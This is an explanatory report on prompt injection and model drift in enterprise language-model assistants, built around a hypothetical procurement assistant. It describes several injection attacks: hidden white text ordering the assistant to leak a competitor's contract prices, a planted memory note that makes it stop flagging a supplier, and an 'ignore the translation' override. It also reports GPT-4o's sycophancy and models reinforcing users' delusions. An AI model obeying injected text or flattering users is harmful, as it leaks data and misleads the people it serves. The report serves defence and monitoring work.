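# Model drift and prompt injection in deployed generative AI systems: detection, testing and control

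## How a deployed language-model system works and why it is exposed

Model drift and prompt injection can both lead a generative AI system that passed its tests to later do something its operator did not intend. Model drift is a change over time in how the system behaves on the same kind of request, whatever the cause. Prompt injection occurs when text that the system should only read, such as a supplier's email, contains an instruction and the system carries it out. Both problems arise from how companies put these systems together.

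### The parts of an enterprise assistant

A deployed system is built around a large language model, a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Most companies rent a model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their software sends text to the provider's servers, which send text back.

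The model retains nothing from one call to the next. The company's software has to resend any information the model needs about the company, the user or earlier conversations, and most of the other parts of the system exist to do that. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions. Retrieval is a search step that fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Memory is a store of notes that the software saves in one session and adds to the input in a later one. Tools are functions the model can request. For example, the model writes a request to send an email, ordinary code executes it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. An agent is a language-model system that calls tools and takes actions over several steps. The deployed system is all of these parts together, including the serving software.

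A hypothetical manufacturer's purchasing department uses a procurement assistant. The assistant reads suppliers' emails and documents, searches the store of signed contracts, keeps memory notes, and can send email and display clickable links. It takes in 50,000 items a day, far more than anyone will check by hand. The company accesses its hosted model through an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version. It could instead use a pinned version, a dated name for a version that the provider intends to keep fixed.

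Suppose a buyer asks whether a supplier's new quotation changes the delivery terms. The company's software starts the model's input with a description of each tool and the system prompt, which includes a rule against showing one supplier's prices to another. It then adds the memory notes on this supplier, followed by the buyer's question. The model first requests a search of the contract store, so code runs the search and appends the clause it finds. The model then requests the quotation, and code appends that too. By the time the model writes an answer, the text has at least five authors: the company's developers, the buyer, the lawyers who drafted the contract, the model itself and the supplier.

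The system's behaviour can change at nearly every step in this process. The provider can point the alias to a different model version, a developer can reword the system prompt, or the contract store can fill with a new kind of document. In classical machine learning, "drift" often refers more narrowly to a decline in a model's performance as its input data diverge from its training data. The broader sense, any change in behaviour, suits a hosted model better because the buyer gets a different answer whatever the cause and usually cannot identify that cause.

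### One sequence of tokens

All of this text reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the boundary between instructions and data as purely textual, so the model has to infer which parts of the sequence carry authority. Developers and providers label each block of text with role tags, short markers that identify it as system prompt, user message, model output or tool result. Providers also train their models to give some roles more authority than others, but the tags are still tokens in the same sequence as the text they label.

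An application can easily let someone forge role markers. Many applications build their prompts from templates, and Rashidi tested Handlebars, a widely used template language and the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit. Its "safe" mode rewrites characters that are dangerous in a web page, including angle brackets, which breaks forged markers that use them. Markers made from colons or Markdown headings pass through unchanged. The Handlebars documentation doesn't mention this difference because the safe mode was written for web pages.

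Genuine tags are also a fairly weak signal. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and found that a passage's style affected the model's internal representation of it more than its tag did. The classifiers assigned passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text.

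Ye and colleagues found that the same measure also predicted the results of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, which is stronger evidence than one chat about gardening. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers detected the least confusion about roles and 70% where they detected the most. For the procurement assistant, this means that a sentence in a quotation can gain some of the buyer's authority by reading like something the buyer would type.

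### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble privately disclosed prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, calling it "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was instructed to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a joke instead, which GPT-3 followed. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security flaw that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and other people's text into one string.

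In these early cases, the attacker typed instructions directly to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the instruction arrives in third-party content that the system fetches for someone else. They built a mock assistant, similar to the procurement assistant, that could search, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. Text planted in a web page or an email could steer it. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and found that instructions invisible to a person viewing a page still affected the model reading it. These demonstrations showed that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. Later work measured how often it succeeds, and real attacks on enterprise assistants came after that.

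Indirect prompt injection matters most for a company because the attacker needs no account or access to the system. Anyone who can email the purchasing department can get text into the model's input. The attacker often wants to exfiltrate private data, which means moving it to a place the attacker can read. For example, an attacker might use a line of white text in a quotation to instruct the assistant to include a competitor's contract prices in its reply.

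A jailbreak, by contrast, is an attempt by the user to make a model break its own safety rules. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, require prompt injection to involve joining a developer's trusted text to somebody's untrusted text. Usage still varies. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a software-security foundation's widely cited list of risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of injection, while Ye and colleagues count only jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role.

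The narrower usage is useful in practice because it distinguishes users who are victims of an indirect injection from users who jailbreak a model because they want the bad output. An injected instruction may also look harmless ("please copy the following address on your reply"), so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an email client that is instructed only to summarise. It reads a friendly message asking the recipient for a quick confirmation and sends one, even though nobody in the example is attacking the system.

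### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, and a visitor who types a quotation mark followed by another command can get the database to run it. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database engine then treats the input only as a value for the blank, whatever characters it contains.

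Willison at first hoped for the same solution to prompt injection, a model interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model at the time already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still hijack it. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his original post calling the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

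In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by making the database engine handle commands and values separately. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no separate route for data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

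David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the weakness cannot be fully removed. He therefore advises owners to treat injection as a residual risk that no product eliminates, limit what a successful attack can reach, and consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

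This argument concerns what the architecture can guarantee, and it is hedged with "may" at its key points, so it does not imply that every model follows every injected instruction. Zverev and colleagues tried to measure how well models separate instructions from data in practice. They add a short probe question x to either the data d or the task instructions s, and compare the model's outputs in the two cases. The separation score of a model g is the expected distance between the output distributions g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d). A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero.

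That quantity can't be computed directly, so the paper introduces 9,160 test items, each containing a probe with a telltale answer. One item asks for the sentiment of a business report that also contains the question of what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. The practical score is the share of items whose telltale word is absent when the probe is data, counting only items whose word appears when the probe is an instruction.

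On plain prompts, the nine models scored between 13% and 73% for separating instructions from data. Fine-tuning (further training) aimed at separation raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also cut the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to, from 67.8% to 50.0%. The models date from 2024, and the test uses the system and user roles as stand-ins for instruction and data, which is a little unfair to models trained to answer users. Newer models resist injected instructions much better. Even in a high-scoring model, though, separation is a tendency learned in training, without the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

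If the procurement assistant takes in 50,000 items a day and one in 10,000 carries an injected instruction, it receives five injections a day. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At the lower rate, an injection would succeed against the assistant about once in 40 days, and at the higher rate about every two or three days. The competitors knew more about their targets than an outsider normally would, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary spam and about right for an attacker who has researched the system.

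### Where drift and injection meet

If resistance to injection is a learned tendency, it can change when the model changes, so a security test result applies only to the version tested. Rashidi ran the same hijacking tests on four models and counted the share of trials in which the model dropped its task and printed the attacker's chosen marker. With the attacker's text inserted unaltered, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 97% of trials, the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%, GPT-4o mini in 68% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Rashidi sent the operator's instructions and the attacker's text together in one user message, a harsh setup that some real applications share, so the absolute numbers may not transfer. The concern is the spread between models, which release date did not predict.

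Upgrading to a more capable model can make a system worse at keeping data and instructions apart. On plain prompts, Zverev and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 kept them apart in 56.6% of cases and the more capable GPT-4 in only 20.8%. They suspect that GPT-4 was better at doing two things at once, so it did the task and also answered the probe, an instruction placed in the data. With a prompt template chosen to improve separation, GPT-4 rose to 95.3% and overtook GPT-3.5, although it may have had an advantage because it had helped write the test items. A test result therefore applies to the model and the operator's prompt together. A company that calls its model by an alias may be running a different model in the autumn from the one it tested in the spring.

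Conversely, an injection can cause drift if the system stores the injected text. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple notebook and exposed it to an injection that included an instruction to save part of the attack there. The payload was only an order to talk like a pirate. After they reset the session, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the note and fell under the attacker's control again.

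In the procurement assistant, the note might say that a certain supplier has already passed its price checks. The email that planted it could be months old by the time a buyer notices that the assistant has stopped flagging that supplier's quotations. An engineer who suspects a model update and rolls back to the old version will see no improvement, because the software pastes the note into the prompt whichever version is running.

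## Where changes in behaviour come from

A company that wants to know why its assistant has changed needs a list of everything that could have changed it. The simplest way to build one is to follow a single request through the system. For the buyer's question about delivery terms, the company writes down every piece of text that enters the model's input, every setting that accompanies it, every program that handles the request, and every step on the provider's servers before the answer comes back. It then notes who can change each item, whether that person would have to tell the company, and what trace the change would leave.

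Who controls each item on the list determines what the operator can do when it changes. The provider controls the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), any hidden instructions it adds to the input, the routing of requests between servers, and the serving software. The operator controls its prompts, any fine-tuning, the reasoning setting and the tools. Documents, memory notes and users' requests come from the environment, and the operator does not approve them one by one.

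In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) add revised safety policies and ordinary randomness to the possible causes, and note that providers rarely disclose enough to tell the causes apart. In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface, so chance could explain the result just as well.

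### New weights: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, measured the effect of upgrades by giving eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On one task, deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. By June, GPT-4 had mostly stopped giving the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to four. It also answered only 22.1% of opinion-survey questions, down from 97.6%, and the share of its code that ran without edits dropped from 52% to 10%.

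A change of format caused the fall in working code. The June version wrapped its code in the punctuation that chat windows use to display code, and the automatic judge rejected it. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70% of the problems against 52% for the March version, so its code had improved. Formatting also contributed to a rise in GPT-4's score, from 1.2% to 37.8%, in an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent's software couldn't parse many of the March version's replies.

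AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected more broadly that the study had found changes in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 called almost everything prime and the June GPT-4 called almost everything composite, so neither was checking whether the numbers were prime. Chen and colleagues later added composites of their own and still found the fall to 51.1%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics excluded composites with any factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which more than half of composites are even. The March model could get many of the even ones right from the last digit.

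*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledged that an operator whose software expects bare code has a broken product whether the model has lost an ability or only added unwanted punctuation. The operator can strip out the punctuation with a few lines of code, but may need a different model if the ability is lost.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers differed between versions because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Answers can also differ between runs of the same version, which is not drift. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions in one case and 7.0% in the other, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

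Chishti and colleagues wrongly cite this study as evidence of drift without a version change. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, and customers could choose between them. Showing that behaviour changes under an unchanged name requires other evidence.

### New weights under an old name

In April 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely, and users sometimes rate agreeable responses highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which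 had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, so a business using ChatGPT that weekend could have learned of them only from the answers.

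A similar change can reach a company's own software through an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest through the API (the interface a company's software uses to call the model) in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August run that used the same 14 opening prompts. In each 20-turn conversation, another model played a trusting user drawn towards delusions or conspiracy theories, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed.

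The results for a GPT-4o alias stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a fault in the test is an unlikely explanation. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, put helpful behaviours ahead by about 2.6 to one. OpenAI's documentation described the GPT-5 alias as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so the alias worked as documented. Any company that built on it had accepted updates in advance, perhaps without realising it.

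### Hidden prompts, routing and serving software

A provider can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions placed ahead of the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, received a version with a modified system prompt. xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and one to a bad update. Pinning a model version would not have prevented these incidents, because pinning fixes the weights and only the system prompt had changed.

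A company that calls a model through an API writes its own system prompt, so it is less exposed to changes in the provider's prompt than a company whose staff use the provider's chat product. A model can also behave quite differently through the two routes. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 12.7 per turn for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT interface, on a scale that weights each instance by its severity. Test results from one route may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour through the other.

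The best-documented changes to serving software appear in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which covers faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault, a routing error, began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Because routing was "sticky", an affected user's next request was likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

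The other two faults affected how the servers picked tokens. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third fault appeared after Anthropic removed a workaround for an earlier problem. Its servers split the calculation of token probabilities across many chips, and some steps used 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit numbers. The steps could disagree about which token was most probable, and the best token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests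 the server was processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic did not report what share of requests either fault affected.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A customer would have found it even harder to detect. If the procurement assistant had used Sonnet 4 in mid-August, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have affected about 400 of its 50,000 daily items. A reviewer who read 50 items chosen at random would have had only a one-in-three chance of seeing any of them. The rate also depended on the host, and never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

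Users who find a model worse than before often suspect the provider of cutting costs. One way to do so is quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues list quantisation among the changes a provider might make quietly, but they don't confirm a case, and Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Chauvin and colleagues do show that hosted models change fairly often. They monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found no change on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nebius, one of the providers, replied that it makes changes regularly but would not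 describe them.

### The operator's own changes

In spring 2026 Anthropic made three mistakes with Claude Code that any operator could make. The faults were in the software around the models, as Willison (2026) stressed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that customers calling the models through the API were unaffected. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Some users had been waiting a very long time for answers, and internal tests had suggested only a slight loss of quality on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

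On 26 March, Anthropic shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt asking for less verbose output. It found that the line, combined with other prompt edits, hurt coding quality, and removed it four days later.

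Anthropic's checks missed all three. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from its customers, that the clearing bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt edits. Stella Laurenzo's published independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session logs revealed more than these checks, showing that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, though the symptoms match closely. The procurement company could keep a similar record of how often its assistant searches the contract store before answering questions about terms.

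Fine-tuning is a larger step because it alters the model's weights. Suppose the company fine-tunes its model on 10,000 past questions from buyers, each paired with an approved answer. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss −Σ log p(y | x), where x is a question, y is its approved answer and the sum runs over all 10,000 pairs. This loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Refusal depends on the same weights, so an adjustment that improves answers about delivery terms can make the model less likely to refuse without raising the loss. If every example shows the model doing what the buyer asked, training also pushes it towards compliance in general.

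Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour for the worse even when every example is harmless. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on entirely benign data eroded a model's safety training, and that Nghiem and colleagues later found that long training on benign instructions weakened resistance to sycophancy. Harmful data do much more damage, as Kaplan's own experiments with deliberately induced drift confirm. Resistance to injected instructions is also a learned tendency, so fine-tuning could plausibly erode it too. A company that fine-tunes its assistant should therefore repeat its safety and injection tests as well as its accuracy tests.

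Reasoning can hide damage from fine-tuning. Kaplan found that a small model fine-tuned on bad advice behaved well when it reasoned before answering, but much worse with reasoning switched off. An operator who turns reasoning down to save money may therefore expose a change in behaviour that fine-tuning caused months earlier.

### Documents, memory and requests

A system's behaviour can change even when neither the company nor the provider changes any component it controls. There is less published evidence for this than for the other causes. OpenAI noted that in some cases a user's stored memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An attacker can also plant a memory note, as in the example of the supplier that had supposedly already passed its price checks.

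Changes in users' habits can also change a system's behaviour. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface was most likely to suggest outside help around the fourth turn and became less likely to do so as the conversation went on. If users began to hold longer conversations, the system's average behaviour would worsen even if the model stayed the same.

A change in the mix of documents can also lower overall accuracy. For example, the procurement assistant might correctly answer 98% of questions about short quotations and 90% of questions about long scanned contracts. If scanned contracts grow from 10% of its work to 40%, its overall accuracy falls from 97.2% to 94.8%. Engineers who scored the two kinds of document separately would see no change in either score, so they would know to look at the scans rather than change the model.

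### An inventory for the procurement assistant

The most useful change the company can make is to replace its model alias with a pinned version. This works only temporarily. AI as Normal Technology noted that in 2023 OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months. For the parts it can't pin, the company can save the model name, prompt version, settings, retrieved documents and memory notes with each answer. An engineer can then rerun an old request, changing one part at a time. If the assistant starts flagging a supplier's high prices again when the memory notes are removed, the notes probably caused it to stop.

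| Component | Who controls it | Can the company pin it? | How a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider | Yes, with a dated version, until the provider retires it | Different answers to a fixed set of test questions |
| Provider's hidden instructions and safety policy | Provider | No | More refusals, or a new tone or format |
| Routing, numerical precision and serving software | Provider | No | Intermittent faults, stray characters, or differences between hosts |
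| System prompt and templates | Company's developers | Yes, in version control | The edit history, and tests run on every edit |
| Fine-tuned weights, if any | Company, on the provider's servers | Mostly, while the provider supports the underlying model | Safety, injection and accuracy tests before and after training |
| Reasoning setting | Company, or the provider's default if the company leaves it unset | Yes, by setting it explicitly | Logged settings, response times and answer lengths |
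| Email, search and link tools | Company's developers and outside suppliers of software | Own code yes, outside services often not | Failed calls, or a shift in how often the model uses each tool |
| Contract store | Legal department | Only as a saved copy for testing | Different documents retrieved for the same test question |
| Suppliers' emails and quotations | Suppliers | No | Counts by length, language and file type |
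| Memory notes | Assistant's software, drawing on conversations and emails | Only as a saved copy | Different answers with the notes removed |
| Buyers' requests | Buyers | No | Counts by type of question and length of conversation |

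## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

A customer can't inspect the weights of a hosted model, so evidence of a change has to come from what the model returns. Comparing a saved answer from March with an answer to the same question in April doesn't work as a test, because a hosted model that hasn't changed will often answer the same question differently.

### Why identical requests give different answers

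Most of the variation between answers to the same prompt is deliberate. The model computes a score z_i for each token i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that customers can often choose. At T = 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and at T = 0 the software always picks that token, which should make answers repeatable.

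In practice, a model's outputs can still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting on Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

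The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Other people's traffic therefore alters the last digits of a model's scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, this is enough to swap them, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

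Hardware and serving software also affect a model's outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran two small open models on their own machines and compared the answers with those from commercial services hosting the same models. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly, even though decoding always took the most likely token.

Providers could remove much of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical, though in a speed test on a smaller model the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced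 one. Customers of hosted models usually can't turn on such a mode.

Some providers offer a hint that a model has changed. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warned in 2024 that identical requests might produce slightly different outputs, and it returned a field called system_fingerprint to help customers track changes. Because the provider supplies that field, a customer who wants independent evidence has to compare samples of answers statistically.

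### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues, whose monitoring found the 37 suspected changes mentioned earlier, compare log probabilities instead of text. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token, so a logprob of −0.20 means about 82%. Some services return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens along with the answer. Because these show how probable the alternatives were, a single request provides far more information than the text alone.

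The method sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output with its logprobs. It repeats this, typically ten times, to form a first sample, and does the same later to form a second. If a token appears in some responses and is missing from others, the method fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value can't be higher. It then averages each token's logprob within each sample. The test statistic S is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

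S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here n is the number of tokens, and ā_i and b̄_i are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second samples.

Suppose the procurement company tests its assistant's model in March and again in April, and the same three tokens appear both times. Their average logprobs were −0.20, −1.90 and −4.10 in March, and are −0.55, −1.30 and −4.00 in April. The absolute differences are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.10, which add up to 1.05, so S = 1.05/3 = 0.35. The leading token's probability has fallen from about 82% to 58%, and the runner-up's has risen from about 15% to 27%.

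Whether 0.35 is a large difference depends on how much the logprobs vary when the model hasn't changed. The company can check this with a permutation test, which doesn't assume any particular distribution for the noise. If the model hadn't changed, the labels "March" and "April" would be arbitrary, so the company pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. It does this 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give an S of 0.35 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Load could still explain it if the March responses all came from a quiet night and the April ones from a busy afternoon, so it is better to collect each month's responses over a whole day.

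To evaluate logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open models, with changes ranging from a single step of fine-tuning to the removal of all the weights. They also ran null tests, which compare two samples from the same unchanged system. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a real change scores higher than a null test, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Logprob tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers.

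The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in accuracy between them is unproven. Logprob tracking is clearly cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 for logprob tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing. These figures assume one new response per prompt each hour. Sampling ten would cost ten times as much, or $1.40 a year for logprob tracking.

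The largest of the five models had 8 billion weights, so the AUC may not hold for the much larger models that companies rent. All the methods also had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA changed the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### False alarms

A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm on one comparison in 100 when nothing has changed. If the procurement company ran the test every hour, it would make 720 comparisons in 30 days and get about seven false alarms from a stable model. Hourly tests across the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored would produce roughly 1,360 false alarms a month, and the 37 real candidates would have been impossible to find among them.

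For the field study they therefore used a far stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and they flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This rule would have missed the procurement company's shift of 0.35, even with a p-value of 0.004. The count of 37 therefore probably underestimates the total number of changes, though nobody has confirmed that all 37 were real. The AUC doesn't show this trade-off because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would be useless in practice.

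Another approach accumulates evidence over repeated tests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026) fingerprint an endpoint every few hours using 800 very short requests and compare the result with a fixed baseline. Their statistics stay valid however often someone checks the running total, and an alarm goes off when the total crosses a preset threshold. In controlled trials, a different model, a new version, different serving software and a quantised copy each triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. Three of the four authors work for Project VAIL, which runs the monitoring service, and they ran few trials.

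A small company can get much of the benefit by acting only when two successive tests on separate samples both fail. If the noise in one test were independent of the noise in the other, the chance of a double false alarm would be one in 10,000, or about one every 14 months with hourly testing. But busy periods last for hours and can affect both tests, so the real rate would be somewhat higher.

### Whether pinned versions change

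Several vendors and bloggers claim that providers change even pinned versions. DriftWatch, which sells monitoring, calls pinning "necessary but not sufficient" on an undated page that offers hourly checks of the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (26 April 2026) claims that providers still ship safety updates and changes to serving software under pinned names. A week earlier, the same blog said that a pinned name resolves to a fixed model whose behaviour won't change (tianpan.co, 2026).

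The best available measurements give these claims little support for OpenAI. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring across 19 OpenAI endpoints. One was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the version in DriftWatch's offer, which they tracked between June and December 2025. When an event does not occur over some period, a rough 95% upper limit on its rate is three divided by the length of the period. Here that gives 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or at most about one every two years and four months. The limit applies only to changes large enough to pass their strict rule. It also applies only to 2025, so it can't refute a claim about spring 2026.

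Nearly all the suspected changes involved models with public weights. Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Anthropic's serving faults of 2025 showed that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. So the two posts on tianpan.co may both be partly right, one about the weights and the other about the software that runs them. At these prices, the procurement company has little reason not to monitor its pinned version as well.

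### Services that return only text

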